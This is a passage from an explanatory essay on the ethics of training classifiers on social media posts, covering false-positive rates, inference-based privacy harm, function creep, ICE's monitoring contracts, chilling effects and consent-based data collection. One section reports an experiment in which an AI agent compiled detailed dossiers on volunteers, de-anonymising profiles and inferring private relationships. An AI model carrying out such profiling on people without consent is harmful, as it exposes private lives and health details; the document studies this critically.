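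Finding more of the people who are ill barely increases the share of flags that are right. If the model found all 2,000 of them and its specificity stayed at 80%, only 9.3% of flags would be right. If specificity rose to 99% and sensitivity stayed at 80%, false flags would fall to 980, and 62% of flags would be right. None of the mental health studies described here came close to 99% specificity in a realistic test. Kelley and colleagues' questionnaire-trained classifier had 52% sensitivity and 63% specificity. On the same 100,000 accounts, about 2.8% of the people it flagged would have the condition, compared with 2% of people picked at random.

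In a balanced test, about 89% of the flags from Aladağ and colleagues' classifier were right. They estimated that this would fall to 8% if 1% of people had narcissistic traits, 20% if 3% did, and 35% if 6% did. Because the test was small, the 20% figure could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

A person flagged by the model in the example is nearly four times as likely to have the condition as the average user. That might justify showing them a helpline number, since a mistake would do little harm, but it would not justify telling their school or employer. An operator might promise that someone will check every flag, but at five minutes each, 21,200 flags would take about 1,770 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The reviewer would spend most of that time reading the posts of people who don't have the condition.

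### Why wrong guesses also invade privacy

A false flag reveals nothing true about a person, but it still harms their privacy by putting a claim about their health in front of people who had no right to ask about it. Suppose the user with the new tablets has asthma and is taking steroids, which can disturb sleep. If a monitoring model reported "probable depression" to their employer, the user would have to reveal the asthma, which they had kept private, to correct the report.

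Most people would not know that a model had flagged them. Tech Policy Press' *AI privacy and the hidden architecture of harm from inference* argues that privacy rules built around data that people can access, correct or delete stop working when a model can generate sensitive conclusions that nobody could foresee. For example, someone who deletes a post about insomnia can't also delete a score inferred from it if they don't know the score exists.

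A false flag would do less damage if everyone who saw it knew that only 7.5% of such flags were right. Monitoring software may well show the label without that figure, and a confident, detailed report is easy to believe. In an experiment with researchers from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR, an AI agent used public sources and commercial databases to compile dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at about $100 each. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words, and the 89 volunteers who reviewed theirs in full rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy, according to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*. Nearly 97% of those volunteers found at least one mistake. When the researchers checked 20 dossiers closely, about 3% of the statements were false. The agent mistook a pet cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister, and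 it cast unfounded doubt on another volunteer's professional achievements.

A more accurate model would misjudge fewer people, but it would expose everyone else more fully. The agent in this experiment was often right about things that people had not meant to reveal. It linked anonymous profiles to their owners and worked out that one volunteer had been in two overlapping relationships. On 88 questions about seven volunteers, three private detectives scored 55% at $284 per investigation. The agent matched that score for $16 and reached 78% when it could spend $70, though the detectives could not interview witnesses or visit places as they normally would. Some of the agent's information came from what relatives and friends had put online, and one dossier mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. The relatives presumably had not agreed to the investigation, although the volunteers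 had.

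## When a model built for one purpose is used to watch people

An AI agent that can compile a dossier on a volunteer can compile one on anyone, and a depression classifier will score anyone whose posts its operator gives it. Change of purpose, which critics also call function creep or mission creep, means using data, or a model trained on it, for a purpose other than the one people wrote or collected the data for. The EU's purpose limitation rule restricts this, but it is an ethical problem even in countries without such a rule.

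### From a forum post to an agency's tool

Suppose the user wrote the Reddit post about new tablets hoping for a little sympathy from other forum members. A university team copies it into a dataset to study how depressed people write. A start-up uses the dataset to train a screening model that helps clinics decide which patients to call first. The start-up then runs short of money and licenses the model to a government agency, which uses it to decide whose applications to check more closely.

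Everyone in this chain can defend their part. The team can say the post was public, the start-up can say the university shared the dataset, and the agency can say it bought a commercial product. Each change of purpose also looks small to the people who make it, because the clinic and the agency both want software that finds depressed people. But a forum member looking for sympathy has ended up helping an agency sort applicants, and nobody was responsible for asking whether they would accept that.

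Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people in distress by text message, shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a company it had set up to sell customer-service software. The charity stopped within days of Politico reporting this in January 2022. Its users had accepted terms that disclosed the sharing, but people texting about suicide are unlikely to have read them closely.

Governments also change the purposes of tools they already own. Kiowa County Press' *How ICE's plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy* gives the example of spyware that governments justified as a way to fight terrorism and later used on journalists and activists. Sometimes an agency commissions its own model, and which people it flags depends on what the builders decide to count. In a contract published by the Brennan Center (2023), a policy institute in New York, the US Department of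 Homeland Security (DHS) asked for software to find "potential pro-terrorist" Facebook accounts and the open groups where they interacted, and to give accounts a "Risk Score". Depending on the attributes the contractor chose, someone who had only joined one of those groups might also get a high score.

### Whether the wrong lies only in the use

Many developers would say that training a model harms nobody, and that any wrong lies in how people later use it. The same model can help a clinic reach a suicidal patient or help an employer reject a suicidal applicant. A ban on the employer's use would still allow the clinic's, whereas a ban on training would prevent both.

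Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and taking the file off a website does not remove the copies. A licence that forbids surveillance deters only people who worry about being caught, and the developer is unlikely to learn that a police force is running the model on its own computers. The developer's last chance to prevent a bad use is therefore the decision to release the model. Jaiswal and colleagues could delete their autism models because they had shared neither the models nor the tweets.

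Strictly, this is an argument against releasing models, not against training them. A team could keep its model on its own server, accept requests only from two clinics, and switch it off when the project ends. But these limits depend on the team keeping control of the model, and companies go bankrupt or get new owners who want to make money from what they bought.

Developers can also argue that holding back makes no difference, because an agency can ask a general language model whether someone sounds depressed, as Gulino and Petrucci did. That is a good point about general models, whose makers can hardly avoid teaching them how unhappy people write, so protection there has to come mostly from rules about use. The argument is weaker for someone who trains a specialised classifier. A model that picks out autistic people from their tweets has few other uses, so its maker should expect the kinds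 of customer that Jaiswal and colleagues warned about. A published model with good test scores also gives those customers a scientific justification they would not get from a prompt they wrote themselves.

### What volunteers cannot agree to for others

Even if developers get consent from everyone whose posts they train on, their model can be used on people who never agreed. In *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (2019), Raina Merchant and colleagues studied 999 patients who had agreed to let them link their Facebook posts to their medical records. For all 21 categories of illness they tested, including depression and diabetes, the language of the posts predicted who had the diagnosis better than chance. The patterns the study found also occur in the posts of people who never took part.

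When a few people disclose something about themselves, software can infer it about everyone who resembles them. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum (2014) call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*. In *You Are Who You Know*, Alan Mislove and colleagues (2010) found that when 20% of users in a Facebook network stated a trait, software could often infer it for the rest with more than 80% accuracy, because friends tend to have things in common. These were mild traits, such as a student's year, and depression would be much harder to infer.

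Under the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff's definition in *Predictive privacy* (2021), someone violates a person's predictive privacy if they predict sensitive information about that person from many other people's data, without the person's knowledge or against their will, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anybody's wellbeing or freedom. The prediction doesn't have to be correct. The definition applies even if the other people consented to the use of their data, so using a model trained entirely on volunteers' data can still violate the privacy of everyone it scores.

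One objection is that people have always drawn conclusions about strangers from studies of volunteers. Medical research on volunteers who smoked let life insurers charge all smokers more, and few would say that this violated the privacy of smokers who weren't studied. But insurers ask applicants whether they smoke, so applicants know what the insurer is judging and can correct a mistake. People scored from their old posts aren't told about the score and have no chance to correct a mistake. Mühlhoff's definition reflects this difference by covering only predictions that people don't know about or don't want.

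Other writers think that the group itself needs protection. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) collects arguments for this view. Software often groups people without their knowledge, for example as "people who write like someone with depression". A trade union or a patients' association can object on behalf of its members, but a group like this has nobody to speak for it. Sceptics answer that groups don't have feelings or secrets, so any harm must fall on individuals. That may be true, but a person can complain about unfair treatment only after finding out which group the software put them in.

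### A depression classifier and an insurer

In a hypothetical case, 2,000 volunteers donate their posts and clinical interview results to train a depression classifier. The developers use strong differential privacy for each author, so nobody can reliably tell from the classifier who took part. A life insurer then buys the classifier and runs it on the public posts of everyone who applies for a policy.

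If the developers promised to give the model only to clinics, selling it to an insurer breaks their promise to the volunteers. If the consent form clearly allowed commercial sale, the volunteers have little to complain about, but the insurer's applicants are just as badly off. They never saw the form, and the insurer still has a guess about their mental health that they didn't provide.

The insurer could profit from the classifier even if its mistakes made it useless to a doctor, because insurers need to be right only on average. In the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, where 2% of the owners had the condition, only 7.5% of the people the model flagged had it. But only 0.5% of the people it didn't flag had the condition, so the rate was about 15 times higher in the flagged group. If each case costs the insurer $10,000, the expected cost is about $755 for a flagged applicant and $51 for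 anyone else. The insurer could charge every flagged applicant $755 more and break even, although 19,600 of the 21,200 people paying it would not have the condition.

Asking applicants to consent to the scan would give them only limited protection, because someone who needs life insurance to get a mortgage can't easily refuse. If most healthy applicants agree, the insurer may also start to treat refusal as a sign of poor health. A rule against using such scores in insurance would protect applicants better than consent from either the volunteers or the applicants.

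### ICE and "negative references"

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, pays contractors to search social media for threats against its staff. On 1 December 2026, the Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, reported on the documents behind this programme. According to later coverage, ICE wanted real-time monitoring of all social media and daily reports on criticism of the agency, and had told people they could opt out by not posting.

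ICE's paperwork supports the first two points. In an undated draft of the contract terms, ICE asked for a contractor to "monitor and analyze all social media activities" in real time. The contractor would report by 11 a.m. every morning, even when there was nothing to report, and include figures such as the "total number of negative references to ICE". The draft lists Vine, a video service that closed in 2017, so ICE probably reused older text. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) reported that the terms were nearly identical to those of 2020, which had led to a $5.5 million contract. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reported that a later version, from May 2025, named nine platforms, including Reddit and Bluesky.

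The Monitor's *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'* quotes ICE's August 2025 privacy assessment, which says people can avoid collection "by not posting material online or limiting access to who can view their posts". ICE's draft terms also forbid contractors to enter restricted sources. But ICE said it would not directly notify the people whose information it captured, so most of them will never know there was anything to opt out of. Deleting a post may not help either, because ICE asked contractors to recover content from deleted messages and accounts.

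ICE gave safety as the reason for the programme, writing in the draft that threats to its leaders, staff and buildings had increased over the previous two years and that attackers had gone on to target ICE facilities and employees' homes. DHS denies conducting mass surveillance or trying to suppress free speech. It has cited rises of 1,300% in assaults on officers and 8,000% in death threats since Donald Trump returned to office, according to YAC News. The department declined to give the annual number of death threats, so the 8,000% rise could mean that one threat became 81 or that 100 became 8,100. Even a few real threats would justify looking for more, but they would not explain why ICE wants to count criticism.

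The purpose of monitoring changes when it includes counting criticism. Someone who writes "ICE frightened every child at our bus stop this morning" has made a negative reference to ICE but threatened nobody. A sentiment model, which rates text as positive, neutral or negative, would probably rate the post as negative. It might also give that rating to a supporter's post that says "Sickened by these attacks on ICE officers". ICE can't use these ratings to identify who is dangerous, but it can use them to measure how unpopular it is and, if the contractor keeps the posts, to identify who dislikes it.

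Besides counts, ICE asked for psychological profiles, people's locations and links between their accounts. Once the contractor identifies a threat, it looks for the person's legal name, home address, Social Security number and employer, and may also list family members and associates. The draft bars contractors from contacting the people they watch, impersonating real users or getting round access restrictions, and it lets ICE audit their tools. It is hard to see how a contractor could respect these limits and also find out which websites people had visited before making a threat, as ICE requested.

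In September 2025 ICE gave the work to Amivero, a Virginia company, on an order worth up to $8.2 million over three years. Contract data cited by YAC News show an average of 15 full-time staff, who cannot read everything posted on nine platforms, so software must do most of the searching. ICE states in its privacy assessment that the tools search for threat-based keywords. That wouldn't need a trained model, but rating posts by sentiment usually does.

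The public does not know which models the contractor uses or what posts they were trained on. ICE did not request this information in its draft terms or in its list of questions to interested companies in *Threat_Mitigation_and_Monitoring* (2025), which covered such things as their size and registration as government suppliers. If the contractor uses a general language model, people's social media posts are probably in the pre-training data, but outsiders cannot confirm it. There was similar secrecy about software from a contractor called Giant Oak, which ICE had used to screen people's posts. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told 404 Media that agencies should not be buying such "black box technology" in secret.

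Maxwell (2026), in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*, reports that two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator, at a New York polling site where she was working in June 2026. They gave her a written warning about a post naming the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete the post and sign the notice. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had published the agent's home address, which she denies, and she has reportedly not faced charges. She has requested the evidence behind the warning, which may show whether ICE's monitoring found the post.

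ICE is also looking for ways to use social media for enforcement. In October 2025 it drafted terms for a second contract, *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025), to help find noncitizens it considers a danger to the public. In January 2026 it asked how advertising-technology companies could "directly support investigations", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. Data that companies collected for advertising could then help ICE find people to deport.

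### The unions' case over visa holders

Three unions, the United Automobile Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers, sued the State Department and DHS in October 2025 over a different kind of monitoring, aimed at noncitizens who are in the United States lawfully. In their amended complaint of May 2026, the unions, represented by EFF, allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views it dislikes, particularly at universities (EFF, 2026). They also accuse officials of running a public campaign of intimidation.

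The government has been open about some of its screening. From June 2025 the State Department reviewed the online presence of all student and exchange visa applicants. In December it announced more checks on people applying to work in specialised jobs, according to the ILRC, an immigration law centre. The Brennan Center reports that the immigration service told its officers to treat "anti-American" views as an overwhelmingly negative factor in some decisions, without concretely defining the term. The State Department justifies its checks by saying that every visa decision is a national security decision.

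The unions also object to the requirement that people in the country who are renewing visas make their profiles public, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. ICE described two ways to avoid being monitored, keeping an account private or not posting. A student who has to make an account public can avoid it only by not posting.

In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case. The government argued that the unions lacked standing, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a real injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Injury is especially hard to prove in surveillance cases, because people may not know whether anyone is watching them. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the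 Supreme Court held that people could not sue over the US Army's monitoring of civilians merely because its existence made them afraid to speak. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it held that people could not create standing by taking precautions against surveillance they only feared.

In EFF's April 2026 filing, the unions replied that their members had suffered more than fear. They listed discrimination against particular views, coercive threats and demands to open accounts, and said the unions themselves had lost speech they had a right to hear. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed the case to continue, EFF announced. His ruling does not decide whether the programme works as the unions allege or whether it is legal. Inside Higher Ed reported that a judge had dismissed an earlier lawsuit over checks on student visa applicants.

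Nobody has publicly established what data trained the tools in this case either. The government may have to disclose it if the lawsuit reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence. The unions' complaint is about the people being monitored, so it would still apply if everyone whose posts were used for training had consented.

### Whether monitoring keeps people quiet

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear the consequences. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney studied monthly traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. The articles had about 3.0 million views a month just before June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. Within two months, monthly views had fallen by roughly a quarter, to about 2.2 million. The timing is consistent with some readers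 being afraid, though interest in terrorism may have been declining for other reasons, and reading an encyclopaedia is different from posting on social media.

In *Under Surveillance* (2016), an online experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government might monitor what they did online. Many of those who took the warning seriously became less willing to give an opinion on American air strikes if they thought most people disagreed with them. If this is typical, monitoring discourages people from voicing unpopular opinions more than popular ones.

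The unions' evidence is closer to the programmes at issue. UAW and CWA surveyed their members, and among respondents who knew about the monitoring of noncitizens, more than 60% from UAW and more than 30% from CWA said they had changed what they did on social media. Among noncitizens, the figures were over 80% and over 40%. The unions wanted evidence for a lawsuit, and people who had changed their behaviour may have been more likely to answer, so the true percentages could well be lower. Still, citizens also reported changing their behaviour, although the programme was not aimed at them.

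None of these studies tested whether the monitoring worked. A sentiment model that misclassifies half the posts could frighten the people posting as much as an accurate one, because they can't see how often it is wrong.

### What platforms forbid

Platforms have rules against some of these uses. X's developer rules prohibit using its data for surveillance or to infer sensitive facts about individual users, such as their health or political affiliation. In October 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union published evidence that a company called Geofeedia had marketed its access to posts to police forces as a way to monitor protests, and Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut the company off. Facebook and Instagram then banned the use of their data in surveillance tools in 2017.

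The platforms had been supplying Geofeedia with data, but an outside group had to use public records to expose what Geofeedia's customers were doing. Enforcement still depends heavily on someone noticing misuse. Buyers may also disagree with critics about what counts as surveillance. Dataminr has long described its product as news alerts, yet the Los Angeles police received its alerts about dozens of protests.

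A platform has no data contract to cancel with a company that scrapes its posts, so it has to block the company or sue. Meta sued Voyager Labs in 2023, alleging that the company had used tens of thousands of fake accounts to collect data from more than 600,000 Facebook users. Most scrapers are harder to notice. ICE's draft terms require contractors to keep their searches from revealing any connection to the agency, so a platform would be unlikely to know that the searches were for a government. Bluesky has even less control because anyone can access its stream of public posts.

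A platform's rules against surveillance by developers give it no defence against legal demands for user data. The Monitor reports that the federal government has ordered social media companies to reveal users' identities in hundreds of cases. Platforms can challenge such orders in court.

### Monitoring that protects people

Some monitoring is worth having. On ReachOut, the Australian forum that Yates and colleagues studied, moderators need to find posts from young people in crisis among hundreds of ordinary ones, and a classifier can put the most urgent first. Members post there to get help, and the moderators who see the flags are there to provide it. Facebook said in 2018 that its suicide-prevention software had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year, but it did not publish figures showing how many had been in danger or had benefited from the visit.

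A well-intentioned monitoring tool can still be unacceptable. In October 2014 the Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed and emailed the subscriber when it found phrases such as "hate myself". About 3,000 people signed up, and the app monitored some 1.6 million Twitter accounts without their owners' knowledge. Critics pointed out that a stalker could use it to learn when a victim was most vulnerable, and the charity suspended it after little more than a week. An app that checked only the tweets of people who had asked for it, and alerted a friend they had chosen, could have provided much of the same benefit.

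ICE also has a legitimate reason to look for threats, because its employees and their families can be attacked at home. In one quite narrow part of its draft contract, the contractor searches for senior officials' addresses and phone numbers that are already online, so that ICE can have them removed. These searches are mostly for information about the people ICE is protecting. Searching public posts for explicit threats is more intrusive, but it is easy to justify if a person checks each result and the contractor deletes everything that isn't a threat. ICE could drop the count of negative references without missing any threats, since it already asks for a separate count of threats.

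## Collecting posts more ethically

Even a monitoring model with a good purpose, such as the classifier that finds urgent posts on ReachOut, must be trained on people's posts. Researchers have proposed several ways to treat the people who wrote them better. Some involve asking permission first, while others limit what researchers collect, store or publish without permission. Most of these proposals do little for the people whose posts the finished model will monitor.

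### Data donation

In data donation, people download their own data from a platform and give some of it to researchers. It became practical in Europe largely because the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes CANDOR, the donation system they built at the Georgia Institute of Technology. After completing a study's consent procedure, participants choose which platforms, kinds of data and dates to share, request their archives from the platforms, and upload them through a personal link. The files stay only briefly on a server connected to the public internet before moving to a protected one, where software removes details such as names, places and email addresses. The website also gives participants examples of what researchers might infer from their data.

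Other systems send researchers less. OSD2F lets people inspect their archive and remove individual items. Port runs on the participant's device and extracts only the data researchers have specified. Dona, which handles private messages, deletes the text in the participant's browser and passes on only details such as the time and length of each message. These details are enough to study whether two people contribute equally to a conversation, but not to train a model on how depressed people write.

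Asking people to donate their posts addresses the objection that they never knew about the study. It can also produce better labels, because researchers can give donors a clinical questionnaire instead of guessing a diagnosis from a phrase like "my depression". But a donated archive may contain messages from friends who did not consent. Zhao and colleagues also warn that automatic cleaning misses nicknames and local references, so they treat the cleaned data as still identifiable.

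Platforms can obstruct data donation too. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) cites Ad Observer, a New York University project that collected data from volunteers about the advertisements they saw. Meta shut down the researchers' accounts for breaking its terms, even though the volunteers had consented.

### Asking by message, or for one post at a time

Researchers who have already found a post can write to its author to ask for consent. Asking works best before they copy the rest of the account, because an author who refuses then loses little privacy. The team has to keep usernames until people reply. Someone else might read the message, so it is safer to name the forum and the study than the illness.

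Asking people for particular posts gives them more control than asking for their whole history. This suits a study that needs a few hundred examples, but a project with millions of posts can't ask about each one. For large projects, the Association of Internet Researchers suggests in its widely used 2020 ethical guidelines that researchers ask permission only from the few people they plan to quote, before publishing. Similarly, participants in *Understanding Public Attitudes Toward Researchers Using Social Media* accepted a statistic such as 63 people reporting insomnia after taking a drug, but were less comfortable with quotations that a Google search could trace. Permission to quote protects people from exposure in an article, but it doesn't cover training a model on everyone else's posts.

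Asking for consent carefully takes time. For *Variations in Facebook Posting Patterns Across Validated Patient Health Conditions*, a research assistant went through a written consent form with each patient in a hospital emergency department and gave them a copy. Before connecting their Facebook accounts, patients saw a second screen listing what the study would extract from those accounts. By contrast, *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025), a survey about sharing X data with university researchers, gave people one minute to read and accept its consent form.

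### Whether volunteers make a worse dataset

The main objection to these methods is that volunteers may not be typical of the people a model is used on. *Linking Survey and Twitter Data* cites consent rates from 19.0% to 96.5% for requests to link survey answers to other records. The table shows four studies that asked for social media data or account names.

| People asked | Agreed | Data obtained |
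|---|---|---|
| More than 900 German Facebook users | about 80% | about 27% |
| 52 opioid-treatment patients with Facebook accounts | 88% | about 49% |
| 404 Twitter users in a German-language survey | 29.5% | 19.6% |
| 309 women in a long-running American health study | 16.8% | at most 1.0% |

Zhao and colleagues report the first result, from a study by Keusch and colleagues. The others come from *Patient Engagement in a Multimodal Digital Phenotyping Study of Opioid Use Disorder*, *Combining Survey and Social Media Data* and *Linking Individual-Level Facebook Posts With Psychological and Health Data*. In every case, researchers obtained data from far fewer people than had agreed to share it. Some of the loss comes from awkward software. In the study of women's health, researchers fixed a technical fault, simplified the instructions and wrote to the 49 women who had consented but sent nothing,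 yet none of them then sent data. Better wording may not help much either. According to *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024), Keusch and colleagues found that trust in the researchers predicted donation, while how they framed the request made little difference.

At the German rate, a team would have to ask roughly 34,000 people with a diagnosis to match Yates and colleagues' 9,210 users with a self-reported diagnosis. At the rate in the American health study, it would have to ask more than 900,000.

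Some evidence suggests that donors differ from other people, but it doesn't show how much this harms a model. Among the opioid patients, all 27 women with social media accounts agreed to share data, compared with 20 of the 27 men. The study reported no significant differences between groups, but it was small enough to miss real ones. Very depressed people may well be the least likely to finish a long download procedure, in which case a depression classifier would be trained mostly on milder cases.

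In *Donate or Create?*, Bagdon, Combs and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to collect posts with consent. They recruited people in Britain and Ireland and paid some of them to write a new post about an event that had made them feel a given emotion, such as anger or joy. Others had to donate a real post that fitted the emotion. More people declined when the researchers asked for real posts, often citing privacy. Those who wrote new posts were older and less likely to be students than those who donated.

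Bagdon and colleagues then trained models to recognise the emotion in a post. On real posts, a text model trained on posts written for the study scored an F1 of 0.42, and one trained on real posts scored 0.41. Posts written for a study may therefore be good enough for training, and they expose much less of anyone's life. But the first model scored 0.58 on other posts written for the study, so testing it only on those would overstate how well it works on real ones. The experiment didn't include posts scraped without permission, so it can't show how much consent itself biases a model. Depression may also be harder to write about on request than anger.

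The best reply to the objection is that scraped datasets are biased too. They contain people who use a particular site, post publicly and mention their diagnosis in words that match the search. Researchers who scrape usually can't tell who is missing, whereas those who ask for consent know whom they invited and can compare participants with those who refused. They can then give more weight to underrepresented groups, though weighting can't correct for something they didn't measure, such as distrust of universities. The reply is convincing for studies that need about a thousand participants with reliable labels, like the one by Kelley and colleagues. It is weaker for models that need data from tens of thousands of people with a rare condition, where researchers may have to choose between a poorer model and one trained without consent.

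### Designing with the people affected

Researchers can also ask a community whether and how to build a tool before collecting any posts, as Jaiswal and colleagues recommended for autism. In *Views on social media and its linkage to longitudinal data*, a team running a long-term British study held focus groups with two generations of participants and asked whether they would agree to possible ways of collecting their social media data. All of the participants thought the best way to get value from the data was to link it to their other records, which can include health records. They probably trusted the researchers more than strangers on Reddit would, because they already belonged to the study.

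Involving monitored people in a model's design helps them more than any other practice described here. A design session on a model for screening university applicants could include applicants, who have the most reason to ask what happens when the model wrongly flags someone. This helps only if the researchers are willing to drop the project when participants object.

### Collecting less and hiding identities

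Researchers who don't ask for consent can at least collect less data. A team that wants to detect urgent posts on a support forum doesn't need each author's comments on football. Keeping fewer posts per person also makes people harder to identify, as the experiment with Reddit's film communities showed. Mental health datasets usually keep many posts per person, because a model generally does better with a person's whole history.

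Pseudonymisation replaces usernames with codes, and researchers often also mask names and places in the posts. This prevents a casual reader from recognising someone, but earlier experiments showed that a language model can still infer a good deal from what remains. To test how masking affects performance, Goswami and colleagues masked people, organisations and places in the training text, added random typing errors, and retrained several models. One model's F1 score stayed at 0.84 for judging whether a post was positive or negative, and fell from 0.84 to 0.82 for detecting offensive language. For guessing a writer's first language, it fell from 0.58 to 0.35. Developers of the first two kinds of model can therefore hardly justify leaving names in.

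Paraphrasing a quotation often fails to hide its source. In *Reddit Research Ethics*, Reagle (2023) tested 22 research reports about Reddit and found sources for all three that quoted posts word for word, and for 11 of the 19 that reworded them. Researchers can search for each paraphrase before they publish it, and *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources* points to a script that helps with this. Changing "still wide awake at four every morning" to "still up at 4 a.m. every day" would probably not hide the source. A safer version would report that a user starting a new medicine described several weeks of poor sleep.

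### Sharing post IDs instead of text

Every post on X or TikTok has an identifying number. Researchers can publish a list of these numbers without the posts, and another team can use the list to download the posts from the platform, a step called hydration. If an author has deleted a post or made it private, the new team can't download it, whereas they would still receive it if the researchers had shared the text.

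When researchers decide that asking for consent is infeasible, they can still restrict access to posts or hide usernames, as they did for two recent datasets. *PoliTok-DE* (Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues, 2025) covers 938,961 TikTok posts about two German elections. Anyone can download the post IDs from Hugging Face, but the researchers share the videos only with academics whose requests they approve. *SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,516 pairs of tweets and replies in nine languages, labelled by whether the reply confirms, rejects, questions or merely comments on a rumour. The researchers replaced usernames with a placeholder before paid annotators saw the tweets. Their university approved the work, and they relied on the public interest of the research instead of consent.

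When Ruiz and colleagues checked the posts about the 2025 federal election 16 months later, 39.7% were gone. They estimated that the people who made the posts had withdrawn about two-thirds of the missing ones, or nearly 199,000. Anyone using the public list will not get these posts, but academics can still request the stored copies. The researchers also searched deleted posts from the earlier Saxony election for intolerant content.

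There is a good argument for studying deletion, since the team found that TikTok had removed about 13% of the federal election posts, while the company reports removing fewer than 1% of videos in any quarter. But counting withdrawn posts doesn't require keeping the videos. The team could have kept posts by parties and candidates, along with those TikTok removed, and erased the ones private citizens had withdrawn.

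SCRum-9's weakness is that its tweet IDs can be used to identify the people who posted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is "simple to deanonymise" the tweets by looking them up on X, but they use IDs because X's rules don't let them share the text. Although usernames were hidden from annotators, people who download the dataset can look up a reply labelled as agreeing with a vaccine rumour and see who wrote it.

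Li and colleagues justify collecting the tweets by saying that fact-checkers had flagged them as possible disinformation. That applies to the tweets that started the rumours, but most of the people in the dataset only wrote replies, and about a third of the replies rejected the rumour.

Publishing post IDs instead of text protects people who later delete their posts but makes everyone else easier to find. Publishing text without IDs makes people slightly harder to find, but the text stays available after they delete their posts. For sensitive posts, it is better to give IDs only to approved teams and require them to check regularly for deletions. Even then, copies may survive elsewhere. Reagle's *Disguising sources and spinning phrases* notes that a search tool for Reddit kept messages after their authors had edited or deleted them.

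### Controlled access and synthetic posts

Controlled access means researchers can use a dataset only after someone approves them. CANDOR gives staff access to one study at a time, bars them from moving data to their own devices, and withdraws access when they leave. Bagdon and colleagues share donated posts only on request, for research. These limits prevent the kind of copying that followed the Bluesky dataset, but they depend on someone reading each request sceptically. They also protect only the posts, so if an approved team publishes a classifier trained on them, an insurer can use it without requesting the data.

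Synthetic posts, which a language model writes to resemble real ones, contain no real person's life story as long as the model doesn't repeat its training text. Li and colleagues used a language model to write 3,431 replies, each meant to show a particular attitude to a rumour, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier did much better when they added real replies from an older dataset, and the best version also learned from about 4,000 unlabelled real replies. The language model had itself been trained on other people's text, and its prompts included real tweets. Synthetic posts can reduce the number of people whose words end up in a shared dataset, but using them doesn't mean a model was built without anyone's posts.

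### A whole project under PETLP

Oh and colleagues propose PETLP (privacy-by-design, extract, transform, load and present), a procedure that combines many of these practices. They illustrate it with an invented doctoral student who wants to train a language model to classify Reddit posts as left, centre or right.

**Privacy by design.** Before collecting anything, the student writes a data protection impact assessment, which sets out what data the project needs, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. In the first version, the student notes that the posts reveal political opinions and that their authors might be identified. The student updates the assessment at every later stage.

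**Extract.** Oh and colleagues describe four ways to get posts: from the platform, from volunteers, from a company or archive that already has them, or by scraping. The student uses Reddit's official data service to collect 100,000 posts from r/politics, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and records the text, forum, time and score but no usernames. A notice on the university's website explains the study, though few members of r/Conservative are likely to see it. The posts cover all of 2024, but Oh and colleagues say that Reddit's service reaches back only six months, so the student would have to start collecting before the year ended. Cost would be a bigger problem on X, where 100,000 posts would cost $2,000 at the price they quote of $200 a month for 10,000.

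**Load.** The student stores the raw posts before cleaning them, instead of after as is usual, so that other researchers can verify the results. The raw posts are the most identifiable version of the data, so they need the strongest protection. They go onto an encrypted university server that logs every access and that only the student and a supervisor can open. The student reviews each year whether to keep the posts and deletes them after at most five years.

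The student transforms the posts by removing any usernames mentioned in them, rounding the times to the nearest week and replacing post IDs with codes. The wording stays the same, so anyone who obtained the file could still find an original post by searching for an unusual sentence. The student rejects differential privacy because it would make the classifier less accurate.

When presenting the work, the student publishes statistics and paraphrased examples but not the posts. Reddit's terms forbid training models on its data without permission, so the student asks Reddit for permission to release the classifier. If Reddit refuses, the student publishes only the method and results.

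The procedure makes a careless project much safer, and the written assessment gives a supervisor something to check. But nobody asks the people who wrote the posts for consent, and the example has no step for removing posts that they later delete. The decision to release a model that labels people's politics also depends mainly on Reddit's permission. The student's assessment mentions monitoring how others use the model, which is hardly possible once anyone can download it. A government could use the classifier to find its critics even if the student had encrypted the training posts. The assessment would be more useful if the student began it by considering who might use the model, and on whom.

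### What researchers do in practice

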